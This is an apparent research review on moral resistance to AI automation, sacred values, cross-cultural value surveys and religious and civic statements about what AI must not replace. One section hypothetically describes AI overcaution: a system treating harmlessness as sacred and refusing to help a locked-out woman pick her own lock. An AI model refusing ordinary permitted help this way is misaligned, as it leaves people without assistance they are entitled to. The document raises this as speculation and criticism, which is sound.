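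Friis and Riley wrote a seven-item scale to detect principled objections. One item reads, "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines". They averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean stronger moral objection, or repugnance. Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026) explain in *Morally Repugnant AI?* that an occupation counted as morally repugnant to automate only if the whole confidence interval for its average score lay above the midpoint of 4. About 12% of occupations, or roughly 110, met this standard.

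The highest and lowest scores that Friis and Riley found were as follows.

| Highest repugnance | Score | Lowest repugnance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges, adjudicators and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
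| Athletes and sports competitors | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

*Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* (Poznań University of Economics and Business) adds artists and funeral directors to the occupations people want to keep for humans.

The 12% figure is imprecise because each occupation had only about 25 raters. The confidence intervals are wide, so an occupation averaging slightly above 4 would have been classed as ambivalent. A larger survey might move some of those occupations into the repugnant group. But an average of 5.9 for clergy doesn't mean that every rater would refuse an AI priest at any price. The scale measures how strongly a group objects to automating a job and doesn't identify which individuals hold a protected value about it.

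Even with the better and cheaper AI, 42% of occupations lacked majority support, while only 12% met the standard for repugnance. Some of the remaining opposition may be practical. Participants may have doubted that the AI would be as good as described, or worried about what would happen to the workers.

People protect different occupations for different reasons. In *What Will Remain for People to Do*, the economist Daniel Susskind separates tasks where people simply prefer a human from tasks where they believe a human must exercise moral judgement. Sports spectators prefer human athletes because they want to see what a human body can do, so a faster machine would not improve a race for them. By contrast, somebody who loses a case before an AI judge may think that only another person has the authority to rule against him, even if the ruling is accurate.

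Questions about whole occupations also miss the lines people draw within their own work. Downes and colleagues interviewed academics and communications professionals. One academic was happy to let AI find the key points for a lecture but not write the lecture, because then it "wouldn't be my contribution". A marketer would let AI extend a picture for a promotion, but thought using it to make a whole show poster took away the integrity of art. Both would probably accept AI as an assistant in their occupation but reject it for the part they regard as their own. In the Poznań summary, support for AI as an aid to human workers is 94–96%.

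Friis and Riley's results are compatible with the single attitude that Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found, because the results concern differences between jobs and the attitude concerns differences between people. A person with a strong general objection to AI may give high repugnance scores to everything she rates, including file clerks, while almost everybody gives clergy a higher score than file clerks.

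The public's moral resistance to AI protects some workers more than others. A file clerk can't count on it to keep her job as a priest can, though she may care just as much about being needed. Occupations where the public resists AI tend to pay more and employ a disproportionate share of White workers and women. Friis and Riley warn that this resistance could reinforce economic and racial inequality while reducing the gap between men and women.

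Researchers have started to test how much better AI must perform before people choose it over human decision-makers. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered an experiment with about 1,500 American adults on AI judges and autonomous weapons, each with or without a human who can override the system. Participants choose between human decision-makers and an AI system that does 1% better, then 5%, and up to 30%. Those who still refuse see improvements of up to 100%. Anyone who rejects every offer on every measure counts as a "never-switcher".

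The design also separates money from other benefits. Some questions describe an AI that performs better, others one that treats people more equally, and others one that costs less. If people accept AI judges for public safety but not to save the courts money, they are probably treating the saving as one side of a taboo trade-off. If they refuse every improvement, they object to the AI judge itself. Participants can also give up a bonus of up to 75 cents to change a donation to a group that campaigns against the AI in question. The sum is small, but it gives the researchers some check on whether participants mean what they say. The May 2026 registration describes the plan but reports no results.

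### Is refusing to trade a mistake?

Refusing to trade one value against another usually leaves someone worse off. A city that will not put a monetary value on a life still has to decide how many ambulances to buy, and may spend its money where it saves fewer people. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, found that people often judge how important a good is without considering how much of it is at stake. Their judgements also depend on whether humans or nature caused the loss, even when the loss is the same. Lim and Baron cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who warned that a government that insists on reaching every goal can spread its resources so thin that it reaches none.

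In *The Cost of Conviction* (2025), the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman argues that people fall back on sacred values partly because doing so is simpler than working out consequences. He says this also binds them to their group, but makes compromise harder and pushes groups towards extremes.

The economist Robin Hanson theorises that people treat things as sacred because it helps them see those things the same way. He builds on the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who held that a shared view of the sacred binds a community together. He also draws on a finding from psychology that people think about distant things in abstract, idealised terms and about close things in practical detail. A sick man sees the details of his own treatment, while his healthy neighbour sees only "medicine", so the two may disagree about it. They can agree if both view it from a distance, as something noble that one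 should not calculate about.

On this theory, people agree about sacred things by ignoring the details, but they also manage those things badly, because that is where details matter most. Hanson's main example is American health care. The country spends about 18% of its national income on it, and he argues that the extra care some people received in randomised trials did not make them healthier. Others dispute that reading of the trials. But the theory does not depend on medicine alone, and he makes similar claims about education, democracy and art.

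Inzlicht's group applies the criticism to AI. Inzlicht thinks moral feeling has stopped people from examining their opinions about AI, which he calls a normal technology. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, is more sympathetic to the objectors. She accepts that opposing AI on principle could be reasonable, then asks whether it is, given what is known about AI and how people come to moralize things.

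A different tradition holds that part of having certain commitments is refusing to sell them. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that someone who would give up a friend's company for the right sum of money does not fully understand friendship. Suppose a woman tells her oldest friend that she would drop him for two million dollars but not for one. Even if she meant it as a compliment, he would learn that he had been wrong about what they were to each other. Refusing to name a price is part of the friendship, so it can't be a miscalculation of what the friendship is worth.

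Refusing to trade can also protect things that people would slowly give up if they calculated whether each trade was worthwhile. A judge who considers bribes on their merits is no longer honest, even if no bribe is ever large enough to accept. Critics of Hanson similarly doubt that institutions such as the rule of law or universal literacy would survive if citizens supported them only when they calculated that it was worthwhile, because each person would often gain by cheating. A defender of his theory replies that societies do better at goals they value without treating as sacred, and that people who valued democracy this way would try to improve it as they would any piece of engineering.

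This reply is more convincing about how to run an institution than about whether to sell it. Citizens can test ballot designs, compare voting rules and measure turnout without putting votes up for sale. The commitment Raz describes also does not rule out all weighing. A man can miss his friend's wedding to sit with a dying parent, and the friendship survives because he did not do it for money. This fits the behaviour of the Israelis and Palestinians who rejected cash but softened when the other side gave up something sacred too.

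Whether people should drop a refusal as AI improves depends on what the refusal protects. If a woman opposes AI in hospitals because she thinks it misses tumours, she should change her mind when it stops missing them, so it would be a mistake for her to say "never". But if she wants a priest to hear her confession because she thinks confession is something one person does with another, a more accurate machine still doesn't offer what she wants, and her refusal can be consequence-insensitive without being confused.

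But calling something sacred does not show that it is like the confession. People have sincerely treated as sacred many things that later generations were glad to question. An objector should be able to say what the refusal preserves and why a machine or a payment would destroy it. Oldemburgo de Mello also makes a practical complaint in *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), arguing that those who object most strongly to AI are leaving the discussion about it to others.

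### Could AI systems treat their own values as sacred?

Hanson's theory has also led to a conjecture that AI systems could come to treat some values as sacred. If many AI systems have to cooperate, they will need shared values to coordinate around. Developers already train many of them to be helpful, harmless and honest. On Hanson's account, these values are good candidates for sacred status because they are abstract and widely shared.

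AI systems could handle such values badly because they hold them sacred, whereas the usual fear is that they will not care about them or will only pretend to. A woman locked out of her own house might ask an AI how to pick the lock. A system that weighed the risks might help her, since burglars can find the same instructions elsewhere. One that held harmlessness sacred might refuse because any association with burglary seemed tainting, and never check whether its refusals prevented any burglaries.

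This is speculation. It assumes that Hanson is right about people, that the same pressures would act on machines, and that training has succeeded well enough for the systems to hold the values at all. The second assumption may be wrong, since machines might be able to coordinate through contracts or shared code without needing reverence. The main test so far was to ask the AI model Claude how well the three values match Hanson's list of 62 features of sacred things, which is weak evidence about how societies of AI systems would behave.

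Some people would welcome AI systems that treat humanity's survival as something close to sacred, because they suspect that AI will not reliably protect humanity otherwise. They would worry more about a system that could be persuaded to stop protecting people in exchange for a large enough benefit elsewhere than about one that refused to consider the trade.

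## How far do these values differ between countries and cultures?

Pollsters and psychologists have mostly asked Americans what they want AI to leave alone. People in other countries may answer differently, though not always because their values differ.

Suppose most parents in one country want an AI tutor for their children and most parents in another don't. The second group may hold a value that the first lacks, such as a belief that only an elder should pass on knowledge. Or both groups may care about exam results and about a child's bond with her teacher, but rank them differently. Or they may agree on the ranking too, but expect different things from the tutor because classes have sixty children in the first country and twenty in the second. In that case, the disagreement might disappear if class sizes were the same.

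Few studies can detect all of these differences. General values questionnaires don't measure what people expect of AI, and polls about hopes and fears about AI may measure little else.

### Ten values and one ranking

Two theories dominate survey research on values. One comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as desirable goals that apply across many situations and guide people's lives. He reasoned that people everywhere have to meet their biological needs, coordinate with one another and keep their groups going, and he derived ten types of value from these requirements. A document on the European Social Survey questionnaire (2023) supports using these types in surveys on the grounds that most earlier studies had no theory behind their questions and so measured values piecemeal.

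To check his list of values for gaps, Schwartz invited researchers in 18 countries to add as many as six that mattered locally. The additions all correlated with types already on the list. This is evidence against the idea that some countries hold basic values that others lack, although the types are broad enough that reverence for ancestors and keeping the Sabbath both count as tradition.

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, asked whether people in different countries also rank the ten types alike. Respondents rated 56 or 57 specific values, such as honesty and wealth, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Schwartz and Bardi averaged the ratings within each type and corrected for the tendency in some countries to rate everything highly. They sampled adults in 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 and about 19,000 students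 in 54. The three groups produced very similar rankings.

| Value | What it aims at | Adults | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 2= | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature | 2= | 3 | 3 |
| Security | Safety and stability | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | 5 | 5 | 6 |
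| Achievement | Success by society's standards | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | 10 | 10 | 10 |

An average can hide disagreement, so Schwartz and Bardi also compared each nation's ratings with the average of the others. For the 13 adult samples, the mean correlation was 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match, and the lowest was 0.80, for Chile. Some of these samples were narrow. China's was 208 factory workers in Shanghai, and South Africa's was employed White people in Midrand. But the samples of teachers and students gave similar results across many more countries.

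Africa was the main exception. Black African teachers and students rated conformity above every other type of value and gave unusually little importance to self-direction, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. The questionnaire, which asks people to rate abstract words on a nine-point scale, worked poorly in six samples, including ones from Nigeria, Namibia and Uganda. But this can't fully explain the African results, because the African samples closely resembled one another. Their students' ratings correlated at 0.94 with the average of the other African countries but only 0.73 with the worldwide student average. An AI assistant that keeps urging people to decide for themselves would therefore fit the worldwide ranking better than the African one.

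Schwartz and Bardi suggest that most societies rank values similarly because groups depend on that ranking. A family or village can't last without members who help one another, so parents teach benevolence early and often. Groups also need people to work and solve problems, and must allow them some pleasure. Schwartz and Bardi consider this theory plausible but unproven. If it is right, advanced AI might change the shared ranking, since a society whose machines did the work would have less reason to teach children to value achievement.

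Groups with similar rankings can still differ in real ways. Teachers' and students' average ratings had a correlation of 0.93, but the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten value types. Teachers cared more about security, and students cared more about pleasure. People who agree that benevolence comes first may also disagree about who counts as close to them.

### Where national averages are far apart

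The other dominant theory comes from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who founded the World Values Survey. Its researchers have interviewed people in about a hundred countries since 1981. Inglehart and his colleagues summarised the differences between national averages using two dimensions.

One dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People in traditional societies tend to say that God is important in their lives, that children should learn obedience, that abortion is never justifiable, and that they are very proud of their nation. The other dimension runs from survival to self-expression values. People in societies with strong survival values put economic and physical security first and are wary of strangers, while those in societies with strong self-expression values trust others more, sign petitions and accept homosexuality. Swedes average high on both secular-rational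 and self-expression values, and Jordanians low on both. Americans score high on self-expression but are more religious and more patriotic than people in most rich countries.

Inglehart's findings seem to conflict with Schwartz and Bardi's because the two projects measure different things. Inglehart looked for the questions that best separate countries, so a map built from them naturally shows countries far apart. Schwartz and Bardi asked how similarly people in different countries rank ten broad goals. For example, a Swede and a Jordanian might both put their families first and still disagree completely about God.

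The World Values Survey can detect differences in how people rank values, and some differences in which values they hold, such as whether religion matters to them at all. Neither of its two dimensions concerns AI, but Inglehart argued that societies move towards self-expression as people come to take their survival for granted, and that insecurity can push them back. On his account, AI that made everyone rich would move many countries towards self-expression, and AI that left millions of people without an income would move them away from it.

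### Most of the variation is within countries

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared how much people's values differ between countries with how much they differ within countries. They used three datasets covering about 169,000 people in total. Each dataset measured values differently, so the result would not depend on a single questionnaire. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries. People nearly everywhere placed high importance on values related to autonomy, competence and relationships.

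One objection is that people may rate themselves against their neighbours, which could hide real differences between countries. An unusually obedient Dutch student may call herself very obedient, though she would seem rebellious elsewhere. Fischer and Schwartz tested this explanation and rejected it. Conformity was the only value on which they found that people agreed within countries and differed between them, as one would expect if a culture were a shared system of meaning. It is also the value on which the African samples stood out.

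*Individual, country and societal cluster differences on measures of personality, attitudes, values* compares differences between countries with differences between individuals. It used answers on 38 scales from 1,600 people who took an English-language test and 429 American college students. Country and world region together explained 11% of the variation on average, while differences between individuals explained 68% to 96%, depending on the scale. The true share for countries may be higher, because people who take an English test probably have more in common across countries than their compatriots do.

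An 11% share helps only a little in predicting what any one person values. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from a country that scores higher than about five countries in six will outscore a random person from an average country only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Speaking of "a culture's values" is therefore risky. If an AI company gave every country its own settings, they would suit the average citizen of each but misjudge many others, including conformists in Sweden and freethinkers in Jordan. Even so, countries can differ in ways that individual answers don't capture. A value can persist in a country's laws, school timetable and holidays regardless of how its citizens answer a survey. Small differences in opinion can also have large effects, since a law may pass with 55% support in one country and fail with 45% in another. Schwartz and Bardi say that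 comparing cultures requires different dimensions from those they use to compare people.

### Forty million decisions about a driverless car

The best-known attempt to map moral differences that matter for AI is the Moral Machine, a website that Edmond Awad and colleagues described in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). Visitors chose whether a driverless car with failed brakes would stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups varied in size, age, sex, fitness and social status. Some included pets, some were crossing against the light, and some were in the car. The researchers varied these features at random so they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

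The site collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Overall, people most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The researchers grouped 130 countries by how similar their citizens' choices were and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern consists largely of Latin America, France and places with French ties. People in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. People in the Southern cluster had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people.

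These are mostly differences in how strongly people rank one consideration above another. Each picture shows exactly who will die, so visitors' expectations about driverless cars should matter little, an advantage over most surveys about AI. But the site had no option to refuse the comparison, so someone who thinks a car must never consider social status still had to kill either the executive or the homeless man. Visitors also chose to take part and were mostly young, male and college-educated, so the clusters may not represent whole populations.

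LaCroix and Luccioni use the Moral Machine as a case study in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), and argue that visitors' answers also don't tell engineers what a car should do. Philosophers invented such dilemmas to expose conflicts between moral theories. In the original trolley problem, most people would pull a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would do both, while a follower of Kant would refuse to push because that uses the man as a mere means. The dilemma doesn't establish which choice is right, so matching most visitors' choices doesn't show that a car acts ethically.

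LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that no benchmark could measure whether an AI system is ethical. They would rather discuss its values, because people then have to ask whose values those are. The criticism of dilemmas doesn't require such a strong conclusion, which someone who believes in objective moral truth may reject. The criticism itself is hard to deny. In 2017, a German ethics commission ruled that driverless cars must not choose between victims by age. The website's users preferred to spare the young, which doesn't prove the commission wrong but does suggest that its rule may be unpopular.

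### Interviews with Claude users in 159 countries

The largest study of what people around the world want from AI is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. In December 2025, the company invited everyone with an account on its Claude chatbot to an interview, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. A version of Claude conducted the interviews. It asked everyone a fixed list of questions, including what AI would do for them if they could "wave a magic wand", and follow-up questions based on their answers.

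The follow-up questions help reveal the value behind a preference. Many people first asked for help with their work, but talked about something else when the interviewer asked why. Someone who wanted AI to handle emails turned out to want more time with family. A multiple-choice poll would have recorded that answer as a wish for productivity.

Claude then sorted the interviews, assigning each person one category for what they most wanted and as many as applied for what they feared. Anthropic says its researchers helped check and interpret the results. The most common hopes were doing better work (19%), personal growth or wellbeing (14%), and help managing everyday life (14%). The most common fears were that AI would be unreliable (27%), that it would damage jobs and the economy (22%), and that people would lose their autonomy (22%).

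Those three fears ranked highest in nearly every region, but hopes varied more. People in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia more often wanted help to start a business, and many saw AI as a way around a lack of capital. In Central and South Asia, 13–14% put learning first, compared with 8% worldwide, and often mentioned a shortage of teachers. North Americans were more likely to want help managing busy lives. These hopes depend on people's circumstances as well as their values, so the differences don't show that Ugandans value enterprise more than Americans do. An American who can borrow from a bank has less need of AI to start a business.

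East Asians were the most likely to hope for financial independence (15%), and they often linked it to their duties towards their parents. One Korean wanted money for their parents' retirement. A software engineer in Mexico was glad to leave work on time, pick up the children and feed them. Anthropic puts money and time in separate categories, but both people seem to be talking about looking after their families, which Schwartz would call benevolence.

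In Anthropic's summary of regional fears, the West worries about who owns and controls AI, while East Asia worries more about what using it does to people. The figures support the first part better than the second. In East Asia, 7% of interviewees raised surveillance or privacy, compared with 13% worldwide and 17% in Western Europe. But 18% feared losing the ability to think, less than two points above the global figure, and the share who feared losing meaning was only about one point above. Anthropic does not offer Claude in mainland China, so the interviews leave out most of the region's population.

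Overall attitudes also differed, with about 36% of Western European interviewees not positive about AI on balance, compared with 24% in sub-Saharan Africa. The best predictor of a person's attitude was worry about jobs and the economy, which was more common in rich regions. Anthropic suggests that people in poorer countries may see new technology as a way to get ahead, or may not yet have seen AI enter their own work. Both explanations concern what people expect to happen to them, so they could hold even if Africans value work as much as Europeans do.

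Self-selection is a larger problem than the gaps in the sample. Everyone interviewed had chosen to use Claude, and 67% had a positive attitude to AI. The interviewer also asked about hopes before fears. About 23,000 interviewees lived in North America and only about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, where early users of a chatbot may be even less typical of the general population. An AI interpreted the answers, and language models have biases that could affect how they classify a conversation in Yoruba or Korean. The interviews are good evidence of the range of people's hopes, but they can't show how common each hope is in any country.

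### When people ask for the same thing and mean different things

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) reanalysed answers from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people across 75 countries wrote a few sentences instructing an AI how to behave. They sorted the answers using a list of values adapted from Schwartz's.

Nearly half of people (49%) requested truthfulness. The next most common requests were being friendly and caring (23%), being useful (22%), being polite (22%) and keeping people safe (21%). But a person who doesn't mention politeness may take it for granted. The answers averaged 40 words, and people tend to write down whatever is on their minds, such as the last time a chatbot made something up.

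Even people who valued truthfulness wanted different things. Some wanted claims backed by experts or reliable sources. Others wanted to hear every side and make up their own minds, and some wanted the truth even if it was unpopular. An AI that follows expert consensus would please the first group, but the last would see it as a censor. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe a similar result from the Global AI Dialogues, a study of ordinary people in Nigeria, Germany and Japan. Participants in all three countries wanted AI in education to be accessible, but the Nigerians took this to mean good-quality output, while the Germans and Japanese took it to mean adapting to the learner.

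People also disagreed about whether AI should seem human. About 15% mentioned the issue, and of these, 57% wanted AI to seem human and 33% didn't. One person thought "a false compassion would go a long way", while others found the idea creepy or feared that AI would replace human relationships. People also disagreed about the restrictions that companies place on AI. Of all respondents, 7% requested such restrictions and about 3% rejected them.

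Differences between regions were harder to establish. Latin Americans were 13 percentage points less likely than others to request truthfulness, and people in Germanic Europe were 21 points more likely to request prudence, which includes admitting uncertainty. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat these results as hypotheses because they tested many values without making predictions in advance. Their two human coders also agreed only moderately on which values an answer contained (0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). All the respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers, and few came from the Global South, with only one African country in the sample.

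PRISM can show which qualities people want in an AI system, but it does not reliably show what they want to keep in their own lives. Participants were writing instructions for a chatbot, so they were unlikely to ask for meaning in life or a sense of belonging. Nobody did, although both often come up when pollsters ask Americans about work.

### Excitement, concern and expectation

National samples are better for judging how common an attitude is. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed adults in 25 countries. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

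Pew's results also show how far Claude users can differ from the public. Latin American users were among the most positive in Anthropic's interviews, yet Brazil was one of the most worried countries in Pew's survey, with close to half of adults more concerned than excited. Anthropic and Pew asked different questions, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat chatbot users as representative of their countries.

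Pew's question doesn't show why South Koreans are less worried about AI than Americans. They may care less about the things AI could harm, or they may care just as much but expect less harm. If most of the gap comes from expectations, a wave of layoffs in Seoul could close it quickly without changing anyone's values.

The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues ask people in dozens of countries the same questions about AI and let them respond to one another's written answers. Each round has only about a thousand participants, so it can compare world regions at best. Asking people to choose between a guaranteed job and a guaranteed income, as the project does, comes closer to showing how they rank their values than asking how excited they are, because they have to give something up. But their choice also depends on what they expect to happen. Someone whose government has stopped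 paying pensions may choose the job because she doesn't believe the income would arrive, while someone with the same priorities and a more reliable government chooses the income.

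## What do religious, Indigenous and civic statements say must be protected?

Surveys record what people choose, but rarely why. Churches, religious scholars, Indigenous groups and campaigners have written statements about what AI must not take away, and most of these statements give reasons. The reasons matter because they determine whether a demand should still hold as AI improves.

### Dignity that does not depend on ability

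*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note by two Vatican departments that Pope Francis approved, makes one of the most detailed religious arguments. The Vatican holds that every human being has dignity because God created humans in his image. This dignity doesn't depend on skill or success, so an unborn child or an unconscious patient has as much of it as anyone else. It follows that people would not be worth less even if AI outperformed them at everything. A hospital porter, for example, would keep her worth even if machines took over her rounds and she stopped feeling needed.

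The Vatican fears that people who treat human and machine intelligence as the same kind of thing may come to value one another by output. In its account, human intelligence involves the whole person, including the body, relationships and a lifetime of experience. It says people can learn from an illness or a sunset in a way that no device working only with data can match. It regards AI as a tool that humans have made, and holds that only humans are moral agents.

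The Vatican denies that human dignity depends on abilities, but much of its case against treating AI as a person concerns abilities that AI lacks, such as empathy and moral judgement. It writes that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment. If engineers built a machine with a body, a personal history and every outward sign of a conscience, the Vatican could still deny that it was a person, but only by relying on the belief that God made humans, and not machines, in his image. A reader without that belief might agree that an unconscious patient has dignity and still wonder whether the machine was a person.

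Not all of the practical demands depend on the theology. The Vatican wants humans to keep ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI, and developers never to misrepresent AI as a person. It opposes using someone's past behaviour to deny them the chance to change, as an automated scoring system might. It also repeats Pope Francis's rule on weapons: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

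The Vatican's warning about idolatry does depend on its theology. It says AI may tempt people more than older idols did, because AI at least appears to speak. It argues that people who turn to AI as something greater than themselves would be worshipping humanity, since humans made it and trained it on human work.

Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in his first encyclical, a papal letter with more authority than a departmental note. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII responded to the condition of industrial workers (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) calls AI a valuable tool that requires vigilance. Under the heading "What must not be lost", Leo discusses transhumanism and posthumanism, movements whose supporters hope to enhance human beings or go beyond them,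 and the limits, heart and grandeur of the human person. He believes the authentic "more than human" comes through grace, the help that God freely gives.

The encyclical includes human limits among the things to protect, although engineers usually treat them as problems to solve. It also applies older principles of Catholic social teaching, including that the goods of the earth are meant for everybody and that decisions belong at the lowest level able to make them (subsidiarity). Both principles count against a future in which a few companies own the gains from automation and decide how everyone else will live.

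The Church has been putting its case directly to AI developers. According to the US bishops' conference (USCCB) report *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), church leaders have been meeting executives from firms such as Google for nearly a decade. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's presentation. His appearance shows that Anthropic was willing to listen, but it doesn't commit the company to anything.

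### Protestant and Islamic grounds

Southern Baptists had reached similar conclusions before chatbots became popular. In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, which a group of American evangelical leaders signed. The signers also base human worth on people being made in the image of God. They expect AI to surpass many human abilities but deny that it could ever have the same worth as a person.

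The evangelical leaders disagree with the Vatican about war, although their two documents start from the same verse of Genesis. The evangelical leaders accept that AI might save civilian lives, and they ask for human "oversight or review" of lethal action. A review could take place after the strike, which Pope Francis's rule would not allow.

The evangelical leaders also reject using AI as a reason to move towards lives of pure leisure, even if society could afford it. Most Americans in the Blue Rose polls disliked the idea of a world without work too, but a respondent who feared boredom might change her mind after enjoying a year off. An enjoyable life of leisure would not answer the evangelical leaders' objection, because they regard work as part of what God made people for.

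Muslim scholars often begin from the purposes of Islamic law, which the medieval jurist al-Ghazali listed as the protection of religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. Jurists have traditionally explained the ban on alcohol as a way to protect the intellect. A Muslim could apply the same reasoning to a chatbot that leaves its users unable to think for themselves, an effect many Americans told pollsters they feared.

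Ezieddin Elmahjub (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics*, argues that Islamic ethics considers both duties and consequences. Some Muslims will judge an AI system mainly by what scripture commands, and others by *maslaha*, the public good. Islamic law also allows exceptions for necessity, so a starving person may eat forbidden food. A value can therefore be sacred within a tradition and still allow exceptions, and the psychologists' questionnaires, which test whether people refuse every trade, might miss such a value.

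Religious leaders can also agree on principles for AI without resolving their theological differences. In 2020 the Vatican's academy for bioethics launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft and IBM, asking for AI that is transparent, inclusive, accountable, impartial, reliable and secure. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it in 2023, and leaders of several Asian religions signed in Hiroshima in 2024. The principles are broad enough for an AI company to sign, which makes agreement easier, but they rule out little that a company wants to do.

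### Persons and their relationships

In *Should Robots Have Rights or Rites?*, Tae Wan Kim and Alan Strudler (2023) offer a Confucian alternative. In Confucian thought, people become fully human by taking part in rites (*li*), which include everyday courtesies as well as ceremonies. A daughter who pours tea for her father is practising respect, and over the years this helps make her a respectful person.

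Kim and Strudler don't want robots to have rights, because rights set one party's claims against another's. They suggest giving robots roles to perform alongside people. Humans would then have reason to treat robots courteously, even if robots feel nothing, because contempt for things made in our image would damage our own character.

The same tradition also gives a reason to keep machines out of some roles. If a robot pours the tea, even perfectly, the father still gets his drink, but his daughter misses out on the practice of pouring it for him.

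Buddhist thought draws the line between humans and machines less firmly, because most Buddhist schools deny that anyone has a permanent self. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor et al., 2022) proposes measuring an intelligence by what it cares about. Its model is the bodhisattva, who vows to relieve the suffering of all sentient beings. On this view, what matters most is care, and an artificial mind could in principle share in it. But the paper represents one group of researchers and Buddhists, and other Buddhists may doubt that a machine could take a vow.

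### Land, kin and machines

The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), edited by Jason Edward Lewis, came out of two workshops in Honolulu. The participants, most of them Indigenous, came from Aotearoa New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific. "Protocol" here means the customs by which a community conducts its relationships, such as how a visitor should arrive or who may tell a story. The paper contains seven design guidelines, along with essays, artworks and poems.

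Under the guidelines, developers should build AI with particular communities, let those communities control their data, and take responsibility for hardware throughout its life, starting with the mining of its materials. The Vatican also objects to the energy and water that AI consumes, because it regards people as stewards of creation. Many of the paper's contributors see the obligation as closer to a family one, because they regard land and water as relatives that people owe care in return for what they receive.

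Lewis and three other contributors, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite, had already asked in *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018) whether this circle of relatives could include AI. They draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought, in which humans are not the centre of creation and have non-human relatives. Kite writes from a Lakota tradition in which stones can be relations, which is relevant to computers because their metals come out of the ground. The four object to treating AI as something people simply own and command.

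The position paper lets each community decide, by its own protocols, what place AI has in the circle of relationships, so one community might welcome a system that another turns away. It does not claim that chatbots are people. In the later *Abundant Intelligences* (2024), Lewis, Hēmi Whaanga and Ceyda Yolgörmez argue that AI researchers have started from too narrow an idea of intelligence, one centred on the calculating individual. They want Indigenous knowledge to shape what developers build, whereas many ethics statements only restrict what has already been built.

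### A coalition without a shared ground

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) spans a much wider political range than any of the religious statements. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, finished it at a meeting in New Orleans that January. Under its 33 principles, humans must be able to shut down powerful AI, and nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The declaration also states that AI should not replace family, friendship, faith communities or local ties, and must not lock society into a future it cannot change.

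Endorsers listed on the Future of Life Institute's site include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The president of the National Association of Evangelicals, a rabbi, a Catholic priest, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also signed.

Such a coalition could hardly have agreed on why humans matter. The declaration mentions dignity, liberty and self-government without giving a basis for them, so the priest can read "dignity" as the image of God and a secular union official can read it as a worker's right not to be treated as a cost. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued, in his secular account of the sacred, that an atheist can also hold human life inviolable. Leaving out the reasons made the coalition possible, but it also leaves the signatories without a shared way to settle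 hard cases.

The declaration's principle on personhood already contains one of those cases. Under it, AI systems must never receive legal personhood, and nobody should design them "such that they deserve personhood". The second requirement makes sense only if a machine could deserve personhood. The Vatican's position rules out that possibility, and the declaration doesn't address what people would owe such a machine if someone built one anyway.

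### Where the grounds agree and where they conflict

| Statement | Why the protected thing matters | The place of a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Vatican | God made humans in his image | A tool, never a person |
| Southern Baptist statement | The same | A tool, however capable |
| Kim and Strudler | People become human through rites and roles | A participant in rites, without rights |
| Indigenous Protocol paper | People have obligations to kin and land | For each community to decide |
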